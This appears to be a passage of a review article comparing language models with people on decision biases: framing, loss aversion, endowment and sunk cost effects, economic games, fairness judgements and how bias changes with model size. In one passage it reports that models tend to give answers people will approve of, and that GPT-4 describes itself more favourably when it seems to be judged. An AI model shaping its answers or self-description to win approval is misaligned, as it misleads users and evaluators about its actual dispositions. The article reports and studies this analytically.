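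The models fell into two groups when the odds were stated. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models from 2025, chose much like the imaginary payoff maximiser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, which answer without long reasoning, had correlations with the maximiser below 0.5. Neither group chose much like the human participants, whose highest correlation with a leading model was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025).

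These correlations come from only three pairs of gambles, presented in many versions. Ge and colleagues chose pairs similar to the classic problems that people get "wrong", so the human correlation of 0.14 with the payoff maximiser is weak evidence of how people choose in general.

Replacing the stated odds with a list of past outcomes is a more informative test. All the leading models then chose less like a payoff maximiser, and the conversational ones much less, while people chose more like one. If models chose by a process like the human one, the change should have moved both in the same direction. A short history can be misleading, however. A gamble with a 70% chance of $100 might pay out in 15 of the 20 listed trials, which suggests 75%, so a sensible reader could choose differently. Many models chose more rationally after 100 outcomes than after 20. But sampling error affects people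 too, and it didn't make them less rational.

Missing odds can also affect a model's choices. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. It strongly preferred the known chance, although nothing in the prompt suggested that the unknown one was worse. People have the same preference, but it is usually weaker.

### Saving 200 people or losing 400

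The most famous framing problem, from 1981, concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. People choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most choose the sure option when it is described as saving 200 people, but choose the gamble when the sure option is described as 400 people dying.

For *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four problems of this kind, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with a gain version and a loss version. The models answered directly in some runs, and in others could first choose up to four of seven cards with more information about the options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how often they chose the safe option.

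| Model | No cards: gain wording | No cards: loss wording | Four cards: gain wording | Four cards: loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 100% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 59% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 98% | 28% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 97% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 84% | 5% | 99% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 83% | 23% | 100% | 34% |

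Without the cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Among 198 students who saw the same problems, the difference was 19 points when they opened at most one card. The comparison is rough because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gain problems first. Ge and colleagues, who matched their human and model experiments more closely, also found that framing affected conversational models considerably more than people.

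The cards reduced the gap for every model except GPT-4o-mini, but most of the information they added counted against the gamble. A model that gambled under the loss wording was therefore given mainly reasons not to gamble, and might have changed its answer without becoming less sensitive to wording.

Paraphrasing the problems also affected the results. Chandramouli and Gernand rewrote each original problem twice without changing the numbers or the gain-or-loss wording. Without the cards, the gap varied by between 7 and 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. A framing score from a single wording is therefore unreliable.

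There is also some doubt about whether the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, cites work by the psychologist David Mandel, who found that the human effect largely disappears after accounting for how people interpret the numbers. "200 people are saved" can mean that at least 200 are saved, and "400 people die" that at least 400 die. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version and worse in the second. Models could be reading the numbers this way too. With the cards available, nearly all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak problem, whose gain version mentions only the people saved and whose loss version states that 400 will die. The outbreak is also the topic closest to the famous original, so familiarity is another possible explanation.

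### Stories and bare numbers

Payne tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on scenarios written for the study, each with a safe, a moderate and a risky option of equal expected value. In one, a coach chooses tactics with two minutes left in a championship game. When the game was tied, the models picked the safest tactic 89% of the time. When the team was 15 points behind, the models picked the riskiest 86% of the time.

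In stories about border disputes and maritime crises, the models also usually took more risks when facing a loss, though the effect was smaller than in the game. The threat of loss made little difference in a story about a business merger, and it made all five models more cautious in one about changing careers. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 (2025) only the mathematics, the framing effect disappeared. Payne concludes that the models acquired the bias along with the language people use to describe such situations.

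The championship result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two versions describe different situations. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left should take risks, since a safe tactic would reduce the margin of defeat but still lose the title. The options have equal expected points but very unequal chances of winning. Removing the story also removes this reason to gamble, so the effect would disappear even in a rational model. The career result is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that the topic can matter more than whether the outcome is a gain or a loss.

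Reasoning models do not resist framing in every scenario. Ge and colleagues found that they resisted it in short gambles with explicit payoffs, which a reasoning model can easily turn into arithmetic. In Payne's championship story, however, o3 shifted about as strongly as the conversational models, and models that calculated expected values were not clearly less affected by the wording.

Some tests find no human-like framing effect. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), the average effect ran in the opposite direction in all seven models, although the test had only five items for each bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b (2025) almost always took the sure option under both wordings unless the prompt named the experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand's direct-answer results are strong for the models and problems they tested, but they do not show that language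 models in general respond to gains and losses as people do.

### Owning things and throwing good money after bad

Loss aversion is also the usual explanation for the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just been given a mug typically wanted about twice as much to sell it as other students would pay for one. If giving up the mug feels like a loss and getting one feels like a gain, a lambda of 2 would produce this gap.

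Tak and colleagues report a reversed endowment effect in reasoning models. Some benchmarks would not detect such a reversal. For instance, *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores its endowment and sunk cost tests by accuracy, so an error in the human direction can count the same as one in the opposite direction.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested the effect of ownership in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. The models bid 2.67 below that on average, and 3.40 below it when the prompt gave them a sum of money at the start and described the payment as a deduction from it. The paper describes this as the opposite of what simple loss aversion predicts, but the prediction depends on what the bidder sees as the loss. Someone who hates losing the auction should bid more, while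 someone who hates losing money they already have should bid less, as the models did.

People and models differ most clearly on sunk costs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* described projects with poor prospects to gpt-oss-120b, with or without a sentence about money already spent. In people, such a sentence raises the share who continue the project by around 35 percentage points. In the model, it changed the share by less than 2 points in all twelve versions of the test, and not at all in nine of them. Naming the experiment also made no difference, although it had made the same model show the framing effect.

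The test was easy because the prompt stated that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective, so a model could answer correctly just by accepting that statement. The money already spent could more easily influence the choice if the project's prospects were uncertain. But other studies also found little sunk cost bias. The paper cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found negligible sunk cost effects in eight models, and He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, found minimal sunk cost bias in models that showed six other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* even found a slight tendency against putting more money into failing projects.

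This pattern is hard to explain as simple imitation. Human writing includes many examples of people who keep putting money into failing projects, along with plenty of advice against doing so, often under the name "sunk cost fallacy". A model trained on both could have learned either habit.

### Consistent choices across budgets

Economists can also test whether a set of choices could have come from any stable preferences. Unlike prospect theory, this test assumes almost nothing about the shape of those preferences. Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) used it on GPT-3.5 in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, published in PNAS.

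In this kind of test, the chooser repeatedly divides a budget between two goods as the prices change. Suppose the budget is 100 points. When A costs 1 point and B costs 2, the chooser buys 20 of A and 40 of B. When A costs 2 points and B costs 1, the chooser buys 40 of A and 20 of B. At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost only 80 points, so the chooser passed up a cheaper bundle and must have preferred the first. At the second prices, the first bundle would also have cost only 80 points, which implies the opposite preference. No stable preferences can explain both purchases if the chooser values having more.

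Economists measure the size of such a contradiction by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. Here they would have to shrink them to 80% of their original size, so the score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

According to the review *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 did better than people on this test, but its performance dropped when the prices were presented in an unusual way. Developers have long since replaced GPT-3.5. A high score is also not evidence of good judgment, because someone who spent the whole budget on A every time would be perfectly consistent.

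Buchanan and Foster found a similar mixture of consistency and sensitivity to presentation in twelve newer models. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. One choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk averse, though to different degrees. They almost never contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and they reliably rejected investments that were worse in every respect.

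But moving an option to a different position on the list could change how strongly a model preferred it. So could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. These changes rarely reversed a strong preference, but when two investments were almost equally attractive, a small shift in the scores was enough to change which one the model bought.

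## Do models share money and punish unfairness as people do?

The choices described so far affect only the person who makes them. To study choices that affect other people, economists use short games, usually played for small sums of real money. The games measure how much people will give up to be fair or to punish someone who is unfair.

### Four games and a formula

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the division, which leaves both with nothing. In the trust game, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. In the third-party punishment game, an observer sees how a dictator divided a sum and can pay to reduce the dictator's earnings.

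| Game | A purely selfish player | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gives nothing | Give about 28% on average |
| Ultimatum | Offers as little as possible and accepts any offer above zero | Offer about 40% on average and often reject low offers |
| Trust | Returns nothing as trustee, so sends nothing as investor | Send about 50% and return about 37% of the tripled sum |
| Third-party punishment | Never pays to punish | Often pay, especially if the division is very unfair and punishing is cheap |

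In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequality aversion, the willingness to give up money to avoid unequal payoffs:

utility = own money − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far I am ahead)

The weight α measures envy and β measures guilt. Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time, and the other counts as zero.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game has an envy weight of 0.5 and receives an offer of 20 out of 100. The proposer would be 60 ahead, so accepting is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects. An offer of 30 is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so the responder accepts. At an offer of 25, accepting and rejecting are worth the same. For an envy weight of α, this threshold is 100α / (1 + 2α), which is always below 50.

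Giving away one more dollar costs a dictator $1 but reduces their lead by $2, which is worth 2β to them, where β is their guilt weight. A dictator with β above 0.5 therefore keeps giving until the shares are equal, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. Neither gives more than half, because that would both cost money and cause envy.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a guilt weight of about 0.54 for Google's Gemma model. Gemma also accepted any positive offer, which an envy weight close to 0 would explain. That would reverse the usual human pattern, in which envy outweighs guilt. By the formula, a player with these weights would share equally as a dictator and accept almost any offer as a responder, however low.

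### Dictators who usually give half

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models released between 2023 and 2025 play the dictator. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction that comes before the user's message.

Models typically split the money evenly, giving well above the human average of 28%. Those that didn't mostly gave more. Grok 3 mini (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) and Llama 3 70B (2024) often gave away most of the money, while Qwen2.5-7B (2024) was more inclined to keep it.

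Some of these results depended on trivial details. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. It also gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. DeepSeek V3 (2025) and Claude 3 Haiku (2024) stayed close to an even split in every condition. One prompt told the model to decide how to "distribute" the money between itself and a participant, which already suggests that both should get something.

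The model's role in the game can matter even more. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models as an adviser to "Player A", as Player A, and as a player dividing money with the user. Mistral Small 3.2 (2025) suggested giving about 6% as an adviser, but gave 29% when playing with the user and 51% as Player A. Llama 4 Scout (2025) suggested 1% as an adviser and gave about 45% in either playing role. Gemma 3 (2025) gave nothing in any role, which is hard to reconcile with a guilt weight of 0.54 for a Gemma model. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

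The models' explanations suggest that some of them confused this game with the ultimatum game. Here, a dictator whose offer is rejected keeps the whole pot, so there is no reason to worry about rejection. Yet Gemma 3 justified a minimal offer by betting that the other player would "accept something rather than nothing", and Phi 4 (2024) justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept 40% to 50%. In a control game where one player cuts the pot and the other chooses a share, nearly all offers were close to half, which is what even a selfish player should offer.

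Cook and colleagues also fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with an added term for random noise, to the dictator choices. Converted from logarithms, the guilt weights are about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the nine models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick (2025). The researchers compare these with a human figure of about 0.42 and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

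The size of these weights should not be taken literally. A guilt weight above 1 means that the player would rather both players got nothing than keep everything, and nobody offered the models that choice. The formula can also predict the same choices from larger weights and more noise, a trade-off like the one between consistency and loss aversion in the work of Ge and colleagues. For example, a guilt weight of 1.5 and an envy weight of 1.8 predict exactly the same choices as weights of 2.5 and 4.1 with twice the noise. The choices do establish that the guilt weight is above 0.5 for the eight models that tended towards equal splits, while the human average is below 0.5.

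Even that preference depends on how the task is presented. When Cook and colleagues disguised the division as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

### Ultimatum offers from 8% to 68%

A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half out of fairness or out of fear of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in both roles with stakes from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model to play for itself or to advise a person, and told it the other player was a person or another AI. The table averages over these conditions.

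| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 68% | 36% |

Llama 3.3 70B's average offer in this table is close to the human 40%, but it combines two very different kinds of answer. With $10 at stake and an AI as the other player, the model offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. It almost never made a typical human offer in either role.

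Offers above half can't come from inequality aversion, since no responder in Fehr and Schmidt's theory rejects an even split. The models mostly explained these offers as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral 7B recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 for this reason. In a later summary, Araujo and Uhlig also attribute the generous offers to the risk of rejection. If so, the models judge this risk very badly, because every model in the table would itself accept less than it offers.

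Low offers can be just as costly. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder rejects anything below 25%, as in the example above. On that assumption, a person who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when bargaining with another person would lose more than 90% of what a better offer could have earned.

Comparing a model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games is a cleaner way to separate generosity from fear of rejection. People offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, than they give as dictators. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten leading models did the same.

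### Cooperation across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50% of the total, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. On a trust index from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano (2025) scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) scored 0.66.

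The models differed most in ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play only once. Affonso told the models they would play ten rounds with the same opponent. The table shows how often the models cooperated across all ten games.

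| Model | All rounds | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano (2025) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

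The last round, round 10, is informative because nobody can retaliate afterwards. A selfish player should therefore defect in it. Both players can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People cooperate anyway, though only 10% to 20% still do in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated about half the time in round 9 and almost never in round 10, so their earlier cooperation looks strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than people do in the last round. Affonso suggests the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges it may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

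Newer models from the same company sometimes behaved very differently from older ones. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini (2024) to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini (2025) and 6.3% for GPT-5 mini (2025). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3, all within about a year. The trends were less consistent among larger models. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less often (35.7%) than Gemini 3 Pro.

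Part of the gap between large and small models comes from the experiment's design. Nine larger models played only against fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates. The other sixteen, mostly cheaper models, also played each other. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), which cooperated in 39.8% of rounds overall. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had reacted to each move as it did, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, closing almost half its gap with Opus. This estimate is rough because some opponents cooperate only with players who cooperate. The design also doesn't explain the low cooperation of GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected even after its opponent had cooperated.

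Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted cooperation better than the model's size or reasoning ability did, although cooperation rates among OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Affonso suspects that post-training is responsible for the company effect but accepts that the data can't identify the cause. Companies also differ in the text they train on and in how they build their networks. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to compare the same network before and after it.

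Affonso calls these patterns "strategic personalities", but a model's behaviour in one game does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Llama 3.3 70B had a trust index of 0.59, near the top of the range, yet cooperated only 19.9% of the time. It cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2%) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%).

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested would accept small shares for themselves. In a different experiment, models were very strict about unfairness towards others. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 people with 4,068 simulated participants, each a model with a persona in its prompt. Each participant saw a dictator divide 30 points with someone else and could reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. Doing so cost between 0 and 9 of the participant's own 10 points.

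People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. Their punishment jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed roughly level up to 20:10. Cost generally affected their punishment less than it affected people's, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, punished more when punishing cost more. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (both 2025) were closer to people, but their odds of punishing were still about 12 and 45 times the human odds, respectively.

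Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. In people, the correlation between this rating and punishment was −0.19, so those who felt worse tended to punish slightly more. In o3-mini, the correlation was −0.73. Removing the question reduced punishment in people and models, and every model except o3-mini showed a larger reduction than people did.

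Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model's report of its emotion becomes part of the text it continues, and punishment fits better after an answer of −80. Asking about feelings also implies that they should matter. Researchers could test this by collecting the report but leaving it out of the decision prompt.

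### Simulated people and the price of snow shovels

Horton's proposal to use models as simulated economic agents requires those models to have human views about fairness. In a survey published in 1986, Kahneman and colleagues described a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair. Horton, Filippas and Manning put the question to GPT-4, a 2023 model, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2026). The paper's first draft, also from 2023, used GPT-3.

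The researchers gave GPT-4 six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices from $16 to $100. The left-wing personas always called the original rise unfair, while the right-wing ones were more tolerant. GPT-4 rated larger rises as less fair, but each extra dollar lowered the rating by less than 0.01 on a four-point scale. In about half of the combinations, it gave the same answer all 100 times, which would be very unusual in a group of people.

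GPT-4's training data probably included the shovel question, so Horton and colleagues translated it into ten languages and had GPT-4 write new versions, such as one about a bakery before a holiday. They also asked for versions that would make people answer differently. The political pattern mostly survived these changes, so it doesn't depend on the famous wording. But it could still be a stereotype of what socialists and libertarians think, and the test doesn't show which of these identities resembles the original respondents.

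Without personas, the models did much worse. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In one game, the options were 600 for yourself and 400 for the other player, or 300 for yourself and 700 for the other player. The models' answers were unlike those of the original participants, although the paper is almost certainly in their training data. Llama tended to be selfish, while the other three favoured the largest total. An ordinary dictator game would not reveal a preference for the largest total, because the total is fixed, so an even split there is weak evidence that a model would choose equality when doing so lowers the total.

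The same models followed instructions to be selfish, fair or efficient almost perfectly. Horton and colleagues used this to build a mixed population that matched the human answers. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53% selfish, 37% efficient and 10% fair. Across the four models, such mixes reduced the average squared error on a new set of two-stage games from 0.182 to 0.094. This makes the simulation more useful, but the mix of preferences came from the human data and had to be added to the model.

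### Generosity with imaginary money

A person who gives away $5 in a laboratory experiment takes home $5 less, but a model loses nothing, so its choice can't show what it would sacrifice. The model might be repeating a social norm that people should share equally, showing a generous manner learned in post-training, or giving the answer the user seems likely to prefer.

The norm explains the many even splits and the sharp line between 15:15 and 16:14 well. It also fits the drop in generosity when a division looks like a currency exchange, since people don't expect a money changer to give half the money away. It doesn't explain why Llama 3.3 70B would give an AI 92% of its own money and 20% of a user's.

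That contrast is easier to explain as a habit learned in training. An assistant trained to be helpful should be careful with a user's money but has no reason to be careful with its own. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout were similarly careful as advisers, but Phi 4 suggested giving about half even in that role, and Mistral 7B was at least as generous with a user's money as with its own.

Language models tend to give answers that people will approve of. Salecha and colleagues, cited by Cook and colleagues, found that GPT-4 describes itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggests that someone is judging it. But if models gave money simply to flatter the user, they would give the most when the user receives it, and Mistral Small 3.2 gave the user less than it gave an unseen Player B. Researchers have also altered models' internal activity to change how much they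 give, which may separate flattery from other explanations better than the amounts alone.

If a model will handle somebody's money, its choices as an adviser are more relevant evidence than its choices when it plays for itself, because its generosity in its own play may be a poor predictor of how it would bargain for a user.

### What people expect of a model that shares for them

People may also hold a model to a different standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 participants in total, using representative British and American samples. Participants rated how socially appropriate an action was and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought the social norm was rather than their own opinion.

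In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate each way of dividing £10 in a dictator game was, on a scale from −1 to 1. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and half read that a person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, but giving £4 scored 0.21 lower when the model chose it than when a person did.

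People judged unfair splits more harshly when a model made them. They also rated an equal split 0.20 lower when a model made it, so much of the penalty seems to be for delegating the decision at all. The penalty was smaller for splits that favoured the recipient, and not statistically significant when the model gave away £8 or more. It was also fairly small when the model gave nothing, perhaps because people already disapprove so strongly when a person does this.

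The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States about rejecting offers in an ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person. They approved more of rejecting a generous offer, of six or more out of ten, if it came from a model. When a model rejected a person's offer, they rated its decisions about the same as a human responder's. People seem more comfortable with a model that refuses an unfair deal on their behalf than with one that divides the money.

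## Do the biases shrink as models grow and reason longer?

The evidence mostly suggests that more capable models and reasoning models are less biased on questions that have a right answer, but it is much more mixed for questions about preferences. More capable models might be less biased because they make fewer mistakes in arithmetic and logic. Reasoning models might be less biased because many psychologists attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct, and these models write out something that looks like deliberation.

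### Trick questions, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models 150 new versions of famous puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. About 450 people also tried them. In one puzzle, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents, which would bring the total to $1.80.

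| | Correct | Tempting mistake | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie (2020) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (2022) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 (2023) | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the puzzles. Larger ones understood them well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answers, and davinci-003 did so more often than people. ChatGPT almost never gave those answers.

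Size probably doesn't explain this last change, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings and exposure to similar puzzles may have caused it. Exposure can help, since davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% correct on one type of puzzle after seeing two solved examples. But ChatGPT-4 also identified the false assumption in 88% of questions such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?", which vary too much for a model to learn a single way to answer them.

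Written reasoning was only part of the explanation. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% of the puzzles right when told to answer without any working. Telling davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting wrong answers from 80% to 29% of responses, but other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%, so the reasoning often replaced a human-like error with a different one.

### Rational beliefs, human-like preferences

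Bini and colleagues extended the comparison to preferences, where they found the opposite trend. They tested three models from each of four companies, all released by 2024: a large model, a smaller one from the same generation, and an older one. The large models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each.

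In one preference question, a shopper can save $5 on a calculator by driving five minutes to another shop. People are more willing to make the trip if the calculator costs $15 than if it costs $125, although the saving and the drive are the same. GPT-4 showed this human pattern in 81% of its answers.

Another question offers a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose the first urn, and they choose it again when the prize is for a black ball. No single belief about the second urn can justify both choices, since its 100 balls can't include fewer than 50 red and fewer than 50 black. All four large models made the same choices as most people every time.

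Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. The table shows the average changes across the four model families, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
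|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger instead of smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

The trend in beliefs is convincing for these models, though some of the questions were easy. The anchoring question included both wheel-of-fortune numbers, 10 and 65, in the same prompt, so a model could avoid the bias by giving the same estimate twice.

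The trend in preferences is weaker evidence because it comes from only six questions, one for each bias. The scoring is also debatable. One question offers an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and Bini and colleagues count refusal as irrational, but expected utility theory allows a cautious person to refuse. However, someone who refused such small bets at every level of wealth would have to be absurdly cautious about large ones. Another problem is that the size comparison treats GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4, although GPT-4o came out a year later and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge.

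Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer models may have more human-like preferences because developers rely more on human ratings in training, and more rational beliefs because more data and computing capacity help them identify the correct statistical answer. These experiments do not directly support either conjecture, since newer models differ from older ones in data, design and post-training at once.

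### Forecasts and stock charts

Six of the twelve models could read images, so Bini and colleagues also gave them two tasks closer to finance. In the first, a model saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast later ones. Each value followed the rule:

next value = ρ × current value + random noise

If each value in a series is expected to be 0.4 times the previous one, and the current value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 20. People tend to forecast a higher number, as if the multiplier were larger than it is. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same mistake, while the forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct.

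But the three larger models were accurate only one step ahead. Five steps ahead, they overestimated persistence, as people do. The best five-step forecast in this example is about 0.5, because 0.4 to the fifth power is about 0.01. Telling the models the form of the rule made even their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information has no effect on people.

In the second task, the models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching movements in a chart are gains. On Bini and colleagues' main measure, this visual salience had a negative effect in the smaller GPT and Gemini models and an effect closer to zero in the larger ones. Only Claude 3 Opus showed a clearly positive effect, as people do. Bini and colleagues report that larger models' investments depended more on salience and interpret this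 as a more human-like preference, but these estimates support a weaker conclusion.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the biases with instructions. Asking the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Asking them to think as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

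More elaborate help did not work. On the three questions based on prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility produced no reliable improvement. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary may also have led the models to imitate how people answer these questions, despite the warning.

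### Forty-five models and eight biases

Knipper and colleagues have much broader evidence on model size. Psychologists wrote 220 scenarios, and a program turned each one into 25 versions with different details. A model's score is the share of its answers that show the bias. Seven models from the Qwen2.5 family (2024) make a good comparison because they differ mainly in size.

| Parameters (billions) | Answers showing bias |
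|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 54.4% |
| 3 | 40.5% |
| 7 | 38.9% |
| 14 | 33.7% |
| 32 | 30.6% |
| 72 | 30.6% |

So size helped a lot up to 32 billion parameters and not at all after that. Knipper and colleagues also write that models above this size can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure equals the gap between the worst and best of the 45 models, which differ in much more than size. The best was o4-mini (2025), a reasoning model whose size OpenAI has not published.

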